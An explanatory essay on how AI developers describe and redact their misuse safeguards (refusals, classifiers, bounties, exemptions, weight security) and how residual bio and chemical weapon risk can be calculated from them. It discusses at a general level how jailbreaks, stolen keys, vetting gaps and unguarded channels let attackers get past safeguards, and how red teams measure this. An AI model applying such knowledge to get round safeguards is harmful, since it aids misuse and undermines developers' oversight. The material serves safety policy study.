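# Disclosing the safeguards of a deployed AI system: commercial secrecy and public risk assessment

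## What protects a deployed AI system, and who wants to know how well

Large language models are computer programs that learn from huge amounts of text to answer questions, write software and work through long tasks. The companies that build the most capable ones, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), offer them to the public. Most people use them harmlessly, but a few want help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. To stop them, the companies give each model a safeguard stack, also called a defence stack, which is the full set of measures that limit harm, from training the model to refuse certain requests to banning accounts. The companies also publish their own judgements of how much danger remains with those measures in place. Outsiders need to know something about the measures to check such a judgement, but the companies have reasons to keep them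 secret.

### The model and the deployed system

A model is a large file of numbers called weights. A deployed system is the model together with its safeguards, its access rules and the products people use to reach it. The same model can be part of two different systems. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while Mythos is available by application to organisations that do cybersecurity or biomedical work. A laboratory test of the model with its safeguards off is therefore a fairly good guide to what Mythos can do but a poor guide to Fable.

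When Fable's safeguards flag a question, a weaker model usually answers it instead of Fable. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists Opus 4.8 as the usual substitute for cybersecurity questions and Opus 5 for biology.

Safeguards also protect only the channels where they run. A safeguard's coverage is the share of users, products and internal channels for which it is switched on, and coverage can fall short even when the model hasn't changed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* is about a gap of this kind.

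### The usual layers

Anthropic described its layers of protection against chemical and biological misuse in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) and again, with changes, in its *Risk Report* (February 2026). "AI Safety Level 3" is the company's name for the protections it gives to models that might significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons. The measures OpenAI lists for its GPT-6 Astra model in its *Safety overview* (2026) overlap considerably with Anthropic's.

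The innermost layer is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model itself to decline harmful requests. This layer is weak alone because of jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help its safeguards should block. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that widely known jailbreaks could get around the refusals of most current models. OpenAI has added a variation in GPT-6 Astra, which refuses a broader range of requests from users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk.

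Classifiers are separate models that check the requests sent to the main model and its answers during a conversation, and block the dangerous ones. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it tuned the classifiers cautiously, so they sometimes flagged harmless requests. It reported that they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

Developers can also check stored conversations for jailbreaks that the real-time classifiers missed. Since no user is waiting, they can use slower, more powerful classifiers. By February 2026 Anthropic had cut back on this review for chemical and biological misuse because the results were not "actionable enough". A few months later, with Fable 5, it began to require 30-day storage of all traffic on its strongest models, partly to catch attacks spread across many requests. A description of a system's safeguards can therefore be out of date within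 months.

Some people have good reason to ask questions that the classifiers block. Under vetted access, the developer checks an organisation's legitimacy and security practices, then lifts some of the safeguards for its staff. An attacker might exploit this deliberate gap by passing the vetting or stealing an approved customer's login key.

Jailbreak bounties pay outsiders to find weaknesses and report them privately. Anthropic's top payment rose from $26,000 in May 2025 to $45,000 by February 2026. The highest sums go to universal jailbreaks, which work across most questions in a field. Anthropic worries more about these than about single prompts that happen to work, because it expects a non-expert building a weapon to need dozens of answers over weeks or months.

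Anthropic hires threat intelligence contractors to find what bounty hunters do not report. They watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks and leaked keys, especially keys belonging to customers with exemptions.

Rapid fixes follow when any of these channels reveals a problem. In 2025 Anthropic expected that it could often adjust a classifier within one to ten days, but that a new kind of defence would take weeks or months. In February 2026 it conceded that the jailbreaks it had found privately had taken longer to fix than it had hoped.

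The last layer is security for the model's weights. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the other layers, such as classifiers, logs and vetting. Anthropic believes that most attackers would find the weights difficult to steal, but it excludes sophisticated insiders and state-backed attackers from that claim. OpenAI encrypts its checkpoints, the saved copies of a model.

Engineers call this arrangement defence in depth, meaning that each layer should catch what the previous one missed. Refusals and classifiers stop requests, while bounties, threat intelligence and most log review only show the company that a request got through or could have. Their usefulness depends on how quickly the company fixes the problem. A list of layers alone therefore reveals little about how safe the system is.

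### Residual risk and the documents that report it

Residual risk is the risk that remains after the safeguards are taken into account. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, defines it in nearly the same way, as "the leftover risk after accounting for our mitigations".

Risk differs from capability, which is what the model can do. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity capability as "Critical", its term for a model that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The rating doesn't measure the chance that a criminal will do this through an ordinary OpenAI account, which depends on whatever stands between the criminal and the model.

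Anthropic's February 2026 report concludes that the company's models add a "very low but not negligible" amount to the risk of catastrophe from known types of chemical and biological weapons. This verdict covers both Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but for different reasons. Anthropic judges that Sonnet 4, the older and weaker model, offers little uplift (the improvement in a person's chance of carrying out a harmful project, compared with other tools) even to someone with full access to it. Anthropic could not rule out significant uplift from Opus 4.6, which knows far more biology and chemistry, so its verdict on that model relies on the safeguards. An outsider could in principle check the claim about Sonnet 4 by testing the model. To check the claim about Opus 4.6, the outsider would also need to know how well the classifiers work, who is exempt from them and how long a jailbreak keeps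 working.

Developers report on their safeguards in two main kinds of document. A system card accompanies a new model and describes its tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, covers one model released in two forms with different levels of safeguards. A risk report is a periodic assessment of the overall risk of a developer's models, taking mitigations into account. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months under version 3.4 of its policy, which it still listed as the latest in December 2026. Risk reports can also cover models that the public cannot use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), for example, discusses Model 2, an internal model that the company does not plan to release.

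### The readers of a risk disclosure

Users have the most practical interest. A company choosing an AI supplier wants to know how often the safeguards will interrupt legitimate work, whether its staff can get an exemption, and how long the developer will keep its conversations. It may also want to know whether the product it is building on could be withdrawn after an accident.

Researchers want enough detail to test the developer's claims and find weaknesses in the safeguards. Their findings can also be dangerous, and some researchers have rules for handling them. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, the outside evaluator Transluce warns developers about universal jailbreaks and similarly severe flaws before making them public, but remains free to publish.

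Regulators and lawmakers want to know about safeguards so that they can enforce the rules. California passed SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, in 2025, and Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that how the state implements it will matter well beyond California. Legislators can also question companies directly. After Anthropic disclosed three security incidents, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that the company had not fully explained which models, dates and types of test were covered by the 141,006 runs it had reviewed, or whether it could now affirm that there were no other incidents. Outsiders need those details about the runs to judge how thorough the review was.

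Investors want to know what could destroy the value of their shares. According to the Associated Press's *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026), Anthropic has warned them that its models might develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place.

Competitors could use a good description of a classifier to build their own without paying for the research. Some also try to copy the model itself. Anthropic says it has caught large-scale attempts to "distill" Claude, or train a rival model on its answers, and one of Fable's classifiers is meant to detect this. The safeguard is an obstacle to these competitors as well as technology worth copying.

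Attackers are a real audience for details about safeguards, such as which topics the classifiers cover, which products lack them and what leads to a ban. In a threat intelligence report on cases from December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic (2026) described groups it had observed abusing its models and tried to measure how much speed, scale and depth the AI had added to their operations.

### The dilemma and four answers to it

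A developer cannot choose who reads a public document. If it publishes only its verdict on risk, readers cannot check it. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (models acting on aims their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A reader who has only those two phrases can either believe the company or not. Publishing the grounds for the verdict, including what the classifiers miss, who is exempt and how long repairs take, would let readers follow the reasoning and could justify trust in the safeguards. But some of the same information would show attackers where to try and give competitors a free account of expensive work.

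One answer is to publish nearly everything. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that society cannot develop safety standards while it has to rely on "opaque judgment". Cotra writes about the risk that people lose control of AI, where the science is young and there are no settled methods of measurement. Companies do not yet make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, so Cotra considers talk of verification and auditing premature. Proponents of openness want the evidence published so that many people can debate what it means.

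Others would keep the safeguards secret. They argue that a safeguard protects people who have never read about it, while a description of it may help someone get past it. Anthropic said it withheld parts of its 2025 report partly to avoid enabling "threat actors". Companies also want to protect trade secrets, which are valuable because competitors lack them. According to *OpenAI и Anthropic скрывают риски ИИ*, a Russian-language article that relays Reuters reporting, OpenAI and Anthropic want control over what outside evaluators publish because they fear evaluators will expose their technology or take it to rivals. Measures under consideration include having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from serving several competing laboratories at once. Researchers object that the information companies call trade secrets often bears on risk.

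A developer can take a middle course by redacting a document, which means removing passages from the public version while giving others the full text. Anthropic's policy allows redactions for reasons that include legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and privacy. The company promises to keep redactions to a minimum, disclose that each one exists and try to give a brief reason for it. In an earlier report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it withheld sensitive business information where it saw no public benefit large enough to justify release. Supporters of redaction argue that most of the reasoning can be public even if some of the facts cannot.

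The remaining answer is to show everything to an auditor or a regulator, who then reports publicly. Its supporters accept that the public cannot see all the evidence and want someone trustworthy to read it on the public's behalf. Under Anthropic's policy of external review, outside experts with no financial interest in the company receive the risk report with only the redactions that the law requires or that protect the company's legal rights. Anthropic asks them to publish comments within 30 days, including their opinion of the redactions in the public version. The policy requires this review when a report covers models that cross a high threshold for automating AI research and also omits so much that a public reader could not meaningfully assess its conclusions. Anthropic must also arrange a review of all or part of a report, though not necessarily a public one, if its Long-Term Benefit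 Trust, one of the company's governance bodies, asks for it. Reviewers sometimes disagree with the company in public. METR, an evaluation organisation that had seen unpublished material, wrote in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

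## How the remaining risk is calculated and which safeguard details the calculation needs

A developer that calls its remaining risk "very low" has judged how many people would attempt an attack, how much the model could help them, how often the safeguards would fail to stop that help, and how much damage a successful attack would do.

### The four terms

A simple estimate multiplies four numbers:

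extra harm per year = N × U × F × H

N is the number of capable groups that attempt an attack in a year. U is the uplift, here the increase in each group's chance of success from having the model without safeguards. F is the chance that the safeguards fail to stop sustained help from the model, and H is the harm from one successful attack. Only F describes the safeguards. U describes the model, and N and H depend mostly on the world outside the company, although strict identity checks might deter a few people from trying.

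Outsiders can put rough numbers on the terms other than F. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) does this for one narrow threat, an individual or very small group that engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. Righetti used past cases, forecasts and expert interviews to estimate how many people have relevant training, what share could make a virus, what share would try, how many of them would be stopped, how often a release would grow into an epidemic, and how many people would die. In the main scenario, AI enables a further 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps attackers plan. The yearly chance of such an epidemic then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which means about 12,000 more expected deaths a year. The 90% range for the higher figure is very wide, from 0.15% to 13%. Six subject experts and five forecasters with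 strong records reviewed the work, and their median estimate was a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. Righetti labels the parameters "pre-mitigation", and none of them describes an AI company's safeguards.

U is hard to measure, even for the developer. Anthropic's February 2026 report describes a trial in which people had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group with internet access but not Claude scored 25% on the graders' rubric, and a group using Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%. But every participant made critical errors, so a score 2.5 times as high doesn't mean that an attack is 2.5 times as likely to succeed. Anthropic concedes that it is hard to estimate from such results how much the model would help with a real project lasting months, partly because experts disagree about how much hands-on laboratory skill matters.

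F refers to a whole project, so a value of 20% means that one group in five gets the sustained help it needs despite the safeguards. The share of single prompts that get through can be very different. In a public challenge that Anthropic ran on early versions of its classifiers, 339 people got past them on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four got answers to all eight.

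### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose twenty groups a year attempt an attack, and each has a 0.1% chance of success without AI and a 0.3% chance with an unguarded model. The model then adds 20 × 0.2% = 0.04 successful attacks a year, or one every 25 years. The calculation omits H because it multiplies every version of the example equally.

Now the developer adds two layers, a classifier that 20% of the groups can beat and refusal training that 25% can beat. A group needs to beat both. If success against one is independent of success against the other, F is 0.20 × 0.25, or 5%, and the model adds 0.002 attacks a year. But if any method that beats the classifier also beats the refusal training, F is 20% and the model adds 0.008.

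Suppose also that one group in ten can reach a channel where neither layer runs. Those groups get full help, and the rest face both layers as before. If the layers are independent, F becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 14.5%.

| Assumption | F | Extra attacks per year | About one every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures, every channel guarded | 5% | 0.002 | 500 years |
| Whatever beats the classifier beats refusal training, every channel guarded | 20% | 0.008 | 125 years |
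| Independent failures, one group in ten reaches an unguarded channel | 14.5% | 0.0058 | 172 years |
| Whatever beats the classifier beats refusal training, and one group in ten reaches an unguarded channel | 28% | 0.0112 | 89 years |

"Two layers of protection" accurately describes the system in every row, so a reader who knows only that can't tell the safest case from one that is more than five times as dangerous.

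Publishing the two failure rates would only narrow F to a range. If 20% of groups beat the classifier and 25% beat the refusal training, F could be anywhere from zero, if no group can beat both, to 20%. To calculate F, readers need to know what share of the groups that beat the classifier also beat the refusal training. That share is 25% if the failures are independent and 100% if the same trick works on both.

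Coverage can matter more than the quality of the layers. In the case that comes to 0.0058 attacks a year, 0.004 come through the unguarded channel. Even if the safeguards everywhere else were perfect, that 0.004 would remain, which is twice the risk with two imperfect layers and full coverage.

### Layers that fail together

Developers layer safeguards because the probabilities of independent failures multiply to a very small number. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) contrasts a single safety technique that fails 1% of the time with several weaker ones that each fail 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, ten of the weaker ones would all fail at once only one time in ten billion. Few people would expect so low a rate in practice, but the basic idea has wide support. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) concludes that current techniques for managing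 AI risk are all flawed, but that layering them can still give much stronger protection.

The layers around a language model may not fail independently. Anthropic's classifiers are also large language models, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper about software that AI models write, defend and test, argues that models of the same kind share blind spots, so the others can miss a flaw that one of them introduces. It also cites evidence that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable. If the same holds for safeguards, a disguised request that gets past the main model is more likely than average to get past its classifier too. But this is an analogy from software security, and a classifier trained specifically on jailbreaks may well have different weaknesses from the main model.

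Biology assistants provide more direct evidence. In *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, Mahato (2026) combined commercially hosted models with separate controllers that could warn the user, redact an answer or refuse, and compared how often each combination intervened on risky questions and on harmless questions about the same topics. Two of six combinations met the study's standard. Both used Claude Opus, and the provider's own refusals already produced a gap of 55.3 percentage points between risky and harmless questions. Adding a controller narrowed the gap by 4.3 points in one combination and left it unchanged in the other. Someone who saw only the final refusal rates would have credited the controllers with a gap that the provider's refusals had produced.

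The controllers were test cases, not commercial defences, and Mahato does not claim that blocking these questions made anyone safer. But the same accounting applies to any set of layered safeguards. An added layer should get credit only for the requests it stops that the other layers would let through.

Correlation between attacks, as opposed to between layers, sometimes helps the defender. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that many of the universal jailbreaks known to it exploited overlapping weaknesses, so a fix for one might also stop others that nobody had yet found. This would enter the calculation as a shorter working life for new jailbreaks.

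### Channels without safeguards

Coverage in the calculation depends on the share of attackers who can reach an unguarded channel, but companies can more easily count the users whose requests bypass the safeguards. Anthropic gave several such counts in February 2026. One large life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions from the classifiers, and a few hundred other users had exemptions. Claude Gov, a version for the US government's secret networks, does not require the classifiers. Anthropic noted that millions of people hold the kind of security clearance needed to use it.

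These counts don't convert directly into risk, because everyone counted has passed some form of vetting and probably very few would want to build a weapon. The danger depends on how good the vetting is and how secure the approved accounts are, so a small, careless exemption scheme could be worse than a large, strict one.

A developer knows about the exemptions it has granted, but other gaps are accidental, as when Anthropic ran contractors' conversations with its biological-weapons filters off. Anthropic regularly sends identical test prompts to its own platform and to the Amazon and Google cloud services that offer its models, and checks that each blocks the same content. This should catch a classifier that has stopped working on one of those platforms, but it won't catch a gap on a channel that nobody thought to test.

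### Tests before and after mitigation

Testing a model without its safeguards gives some idea of U but none of F. If testers get no dangerous help from the deployed system, the safeguards may have blocked it, or the model may have been unable to provide it.

In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) want developers to publish the results of safety tests run before and after mitigation. The pre-mitigation test uses a version of the model that refuses nothing, which approximates what an attacker could do after getting around every safeguard. The post-mitigation test uses the system that customers get. It can only set a lower limit on the harm, because someone may later find a better jailbreak.

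Their argument relies on pairs of systems that get the same result in one test. Suppose two models both refuse every dangerous request in a test after mitigation. If one also lacks dangerous knowledge, even releasing its weights is probably safe. If the other has that knowledge, it may be safe to offer through the company's own service, but a thief or a successful jailbreaker would get something dangerous. A test before mitigation can't distinguish a capable model with strong safeguards from an equally capable one that complies with any request. The test after mitigation is useful even for a weak model, since poor refusals are a warning about the safeguards on its stronger successors.

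Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, tried this on four models that are now long out of date. They had no access to unguarded versions, so they measured knowledge with chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger refusals. Then they turned the questions into realistic dangerous requests and counted how often each model complied. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70–75% on knowledge, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but it scored only 45% on knowledge. Both measures are therefore needed to tell the three models apart. The researchers acknowledged that their thresholds for sorting the models were arbitrary, and they tested whether the models would answer realistic requests, not how well they would resist a determined attacker.

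A survey of company practice in early 2025 found that Google had published only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5, and Anthropic only results from a "low-refusal" version for Claude 3 and 3.5. OpenAI had published both kinds of results for o1. Anthropic's later reports also include both, but the results are still difficult to combine. The uplift trial produced a score for written plans and the classifier challenge produced a number of questions answered, so multiplying them would not give a meaningful measure of risk.

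### From red-team effort to a yearly risk

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK AI Security Institute, explains how to build one for safeguards against misuse. The institute, a government body that tests advanced models, asks developers to say what the safeguards must achieve and against whom, describe the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and finally decide whether all this is enough. The description should cover measures that keep attackers out of the system, measures that stop them from getting harmful help once they are in, and measures that keep the first two effective over time. The principles do not cover protection against model theft.

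A developer can use these principles to decide what evidence to collect, but not to work out how much risk that evidence implies. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through that calculation for an imaginary developer. Its main idea is that safeguards slow attackers down, and that attackers have limited time.

Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents what a real project would need. Skilled testers (a red team) then try to get the guarded system to answer them. The developer records how many hours each tester spends and how many requests succeed, scoring every answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's answer). For each tester, this gives a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent.

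Banned testers would stop producing data, so the developer leaves their accounts open, tells them when it would have banned them, and adds time to their score. To decide how much time to add, a separate team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks and open a new account. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that testing every safeguard at once is often impractical. But testing them separately brings back the problem of correlation, because the groups that are best at jailbreaks may also be the quickest at opening new accounts.

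The yearly risk is then

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year and D the expected damage from a success. The chance that an attempt of length t succeeds is p(t), and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep going. The integral is the average chance of success over patient and impatient attackers. The developer works out R for a world without the AI system and again for a world with the guarded system. The difference is the risk that the system adds.

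The safeguards come in through a second equation:

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests, Q is the number per day that an attacker would make without safeguards, and E(r) is the extra time it takes to get r answers past the safeguards. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attacker needs 60 answers and would ask for two a day. With an unguarded model, this takes 30 days. If evading the safeguards adds 45 days, the attacker's chance of success on day 75 is the same as it would have been on day 30 with an unguarded model. Attackers who give up before day 75 don't get all 60 answers.

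F is therefore not fixed in this version. The same safeguards may stop most people who would give up after a month but hardly anyone who would work for two years. The four people who answered all eight questions in Anthropic's challenge needed 50 hours on average, which is short compared with a project of several months. But they were skilled and had feedback on their answers, most of those who answered one question never got through all eight, and a real attacker's jailbreak might stop working before the project ended.

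The speed of repair also matters. Clymer and colleagues simulate what happens if a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to exceed the acceptable threshold, because attackers still need time to complete their projects. A developer that fixes the problem or restricts access within one month keeps the risk below the threshold. They call the one-month figure arbitrary, and a real developer would have to show that it can meet its deadline.

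The accuracy of the estimate depends on the quality of the red team. Clymer and colleagues want testers who are more capable than the attackers, have no shares in the company, earn large sums for success, and can choose the easiest requests first. The testers should also know at least as much about the safeguards as attackers will. If the developer intends to publish a description of its safeguards, the testers need that description during the test. Otherwise, the test will overestimate how long the safeguards delay attackers.

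Even with a perfect red team, experts have to guess the number of attempts, the damage and the attackers' patience. Clymer and colleagues call the result "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". The model covers novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks on an attempt. It assumes that AI affects only the time they need, and that they attempt attacks at a constant rate. The argument fails for attacks that need only a few answers or a few days, because the developer could not react in time. Pessimistic assumptions throughout would make the estimate safer, but they might lead companies to restrict products unnecessarily.

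In the safety case, coverage is assumed rather than measured. The argument holds only if the tested safeguards represent those in deployment and the developer keeps them running. A red team that attacks the guarded system for a thousand hours will learn nothing about a channel where the classifier is off, and E(r) is zero for an attacker who finds that channel.

Anthropic declined to calculate anything like R in its 2025 report. It said that confident quantitative statements about the risk of catastrophe were not yet feasible, and instead set a qualitative goal of putting significant obstacles on the most likely paths to harm. Clymer and colleagues think that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. Anthropic's position is reasonable for the whole calculation, because the top of Righetti's 90% range is more than eighty times the bottom. It is weaker for the effect of the safeguards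 alone, because N, U and H cancel out of the simple formula when one compares the same model with and without its safeguards. People who disagree completely about the number of would-be terrorists can therefore still agree on whether the safeguards remove 95% of the added risk or only 72%.

### What different publications have to reveal

The least a company can publish is its conclusion alone, which reveals nothing about the safeguards. For example, Meta wrote of its Llama 3.1 model that it had not detected "a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities". Bowen and colleagues point out that this does not even make clear whether the safeguards were on during the tests.

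A company can also publish a verdict with evidence that readers can examine, as Anthropic did in 2025. To do this, it has to reveal which layers exist, how the whole stack performed in tests, roughly where it runs, how long repairs take, and how the tested version differs from the deployed one. Anthropic disclosed that its production classifiers were smaller than those in its public challenge and that it had aimed for fewer false alarms, so the deployed system might be less robust. Without that disclosure, readers would have assumed that the challenge results applied equally to the deployed system. The company does not have to publish a classifier's training data or the exact rules it applies.

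Evidence of this sort lets readers find weak steps in the argument, but usually doesn't let them calculate the result. For example, Anthropic expected that highly effective and publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. By February 2026 it knew of none in more than six months. The original estimate doesn't give a value for F of 10–20%, because how much the access helps depends on the attacker. Over a 90-day project, the estimate would allow 9 to 18 days of access. That is plenty for an attacker who can collect dozens of useful answers in a day, but one who needs advice each time an experiment goes wrong might get stuck while no jailbreak is available. Anthropic thinks that attackers need sustained help but says it isn't sure.

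The most demanding option is an estimate that outsiders can recompute with different assumptions. Both Righetti and Clymer and colleagues have put interactive versions of their models online. Neither model exposes real safeguards, because Righetti's leaves them out and the developer in the safety case is imaginary. A real company would have to add the chance that an attacker beats all the layers together (or each layer's failure rate on what the others let through), the share of attackers who can reach an unguarded channel, the delay that the safeguards cause, and the time to repair them. The result is sensitive to these numbers. Multiplying Righetti's 12,000 additional deaths by the invented values of F gives between 600 and 3,360 deaths a year.

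The calculation uses rates and durations, not details of how the safeguards are designed. A company could say that one attacker in ten might reach an unguarded channel without saying which channel. Readers could then repeat the calculation, but they would not know whether its inputs were right. To check them, a sceptical reader would want to see the test questions, the testers' qualifications and what the testers knew in advance, along with some assurance that the list of channels was complete. Each of these would bring the reader closer to the details that companies want to protect.

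Some proposals for safeguard reporting deal with this by giving some readers more detail than others. The AI Security Institute accepts that not every party needs the commercially sensitive details. It suggests that outside reviewers see the full justification, while the public gets a version that may contain redactions. Bowen and colleagues propose that companies tell the public at least whether a model has crossed set thresholds of dangerous capability, and give government bodies the detailed methods and results.

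## What developers publish about their safeguards and what they black out

Anthropic publishes more than its competitors do about how its safeguards fail. When its second Risk Report came out on 14 August 2026, The Next Web remarked that no rival had published anything comparable. Most of what outsiders know about redaction in practice therefore comes from Anthropic. In February 2026 the company published a conclusion about biological weapons with several passages blacked out, and in August it had to revise that conclusion because of a fault it hadn't known about.

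### Promises made in advance

Many developers publish a safety framework, which is a policy for finding, measuring and reducing catastrophic risks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is one example. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

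Stelling and colleagues want a framework to state how much risk the company will accept and to pair two kinds of measurement. One, such as a model's score on a test of weapons knowledge, tracks the danger, and the other tracks how well a safeguard works. When the danger passes a certain level, the safeguard must reach a matching level, and the company should explain why that keeps the remaining risk below its limit. In the formula above, if U rose, the company would have to show a lower F.

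All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance, and many of their thresholds rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" that nobody can measure. Several companies compare their risk with that of their competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its commitments. Companies also tend to commit to developing safeguards later, so readers can't judge in advance whether those safeguards will be good enough.

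A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Stelling and colleagues treat this as evidence against the claim that stronger commitments are impractical. They acknowledge that their scores measure what companies write down, which may differ from what companies do. For example, a company with a good framework could have its classifier switched off.

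Some frameworks grew weaker when revised, and outsiders can't easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat without a list of changes and the reasons for them. Anthropic's August report includes such a list, so readers can see changes they may well dislike. One concerns novel weapons, meaning weapons engineered to be worse than any known today. The old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" attackers, while the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says that its models may provide significant uplift to the relevant attackers but do not meet the new threshold.

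### What companies report about particular models

Frameworks describe what companies intend to do, so outsiders depend on system cards and similar documents for evidence about deployed systems. Companies report different parts of the risk assessment in these documents. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra lists the layers of safeguards and gives the model a capability rating. The older disclosures for Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 reported less. Meta gave only a conclusion, and Google gave only results with safeguards in place. These older disclosures don't show what either company does today.

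Elon Musk has said that xAI, the maker of the Grok models, has no safety department because everyone there is responsible for safety. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds this alarming, especially if true. It is also unclear who at a company without a safety department would compile an account of its residual risk.

Anthropic goes beyond rating capabilities and judges the remaining risk from each of four threats. In August it also quantified one of these risks. According to thezvi, Anthropic estimates a 1–10% chance that any given well-resourced group tries to build a novel weapon far worse than COVID-19, a 1–10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5–20% chance per decade that someone then uses or accidentally releases the weapon. The resulting chance of such a catastrophe is about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which is what these figures give if there are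 ten such groups. thezvi considers several inputs too low, particularly the chance of an accidental release.

This is more quantitative than anything in Anthropic's 2025 report, but it estimates the threat, and none of its three factors measures how often a safeguard fails. The classifiers also mainly address a different threat, a small group trying to make a known weapon.

Companies could say more about the number of attempts, N, since their own records should contain information that outsiders can only guess at. In September 2026 Anthropic said that no company had yet publicly shared evidence of possible misuse of its platforms to develop biological weapons (Zimmermann, 2026, *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models misused to develop biological weapons*). Until then, anyone estimating N had to rely on past attacks and expert opinion.

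### The biological-weapons chapter of February 2026

Anthropic's February chapter on known chemical and biological weapons rates two risks as "very low but not negligible". The first is the risk that Anthropic's models add to the risk from other developers' models. The second is the risk there would be if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's.

Anthropic's document on the risk of Claude Opus 4.6, then its strongest model, includes results from an older model. The uplift trial and expert red-teaming in the results table's Opus 4.6 column used Claude Opus 4. Anthropic reserves the expensive trials for weaker models, where the result decides whether a model needs the stronger safeguards, and Opus 4.6 was going to get those anyway. Opus 4 also got them, although the people it helped scored below the threshold of 2.8 times the control group's score. Reserving trials this way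 makes sense for deciding which models to protect, but it means that nobody had run the trial on the model whose risk the document was meant to state. The tests Anthropic did run on Opus 4.6 are not reassuring. On a multiple-choice virology test with images, it scored 48%, while human experts scored 22%.

The chapter is frank about several of the safeguards and nearly silent about others.

| Part of the chapter | What Anthropic printed | What it marked as removed |
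|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | They check questions and answers in real time, and Anthropic has changed them repeatedly since May 2025 | Nothing |
| Exemptions | Up to 10,000 for one life sciences company, a few hundred for other users, and no required classifiers on Claude Gov | Text about the vetting process, the other users and a new test of potential harm |
| Bounties | Up to $45,000 for a universal jailbreak, eight test questions, more than 100 active hackers a month | Some text |
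| Threat intelligence | Contractors look for public jailbreaks, black markets and leaked keys | Some text |
| Log review | Anthropic has given it less priority | Nothing |
| Response to jailbreaks | Four considerations that affect how and when Anthropic responds | Nothing |
| Section 4.5.2.8 | The section number | The whole section, including its title |
| Ways for an attacker to get sustained help | Seven | An eighth |

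Anthropic marked ten removals in the chapter. It cited public safety for eight and gave no reason for two: the eighth route to getting help, and one item in a list of recent changes to the safeguards. It did not cite trade secrets for any of them, although it used that justification in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, which labels its cuts "intellectual property protection". Readers can see from the labels which argument for secrecy the company relies on, but not how much text it removed.

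Readers can judge the safeguards without the names of the black markets that the contractors watch, if that is what was cut, but it is harder to judge them without the text removed from beside the claim that most jailbreaks make the model's answers worse, "sometimes substantially". Anthropic uses this claim several times to argue that an attacker with a working jailbreak would still get less help than the unguarded model could give. In the public version, Anthropic says only that the claim comes from limited testing. Even a fairly common jailbreak might be tolerable if the degradation is large, but the argument is much less reassuring if it is small.

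The missing section appears among the mitigations, so it probably describes another safeguard, or perhaps a limitation of one. A reader who trusts Anthropic may lower the estimate of F a little because of this unseen safeguard, while a sceptical reader will give it no weight. They cannot settle the disagreement from the public text.

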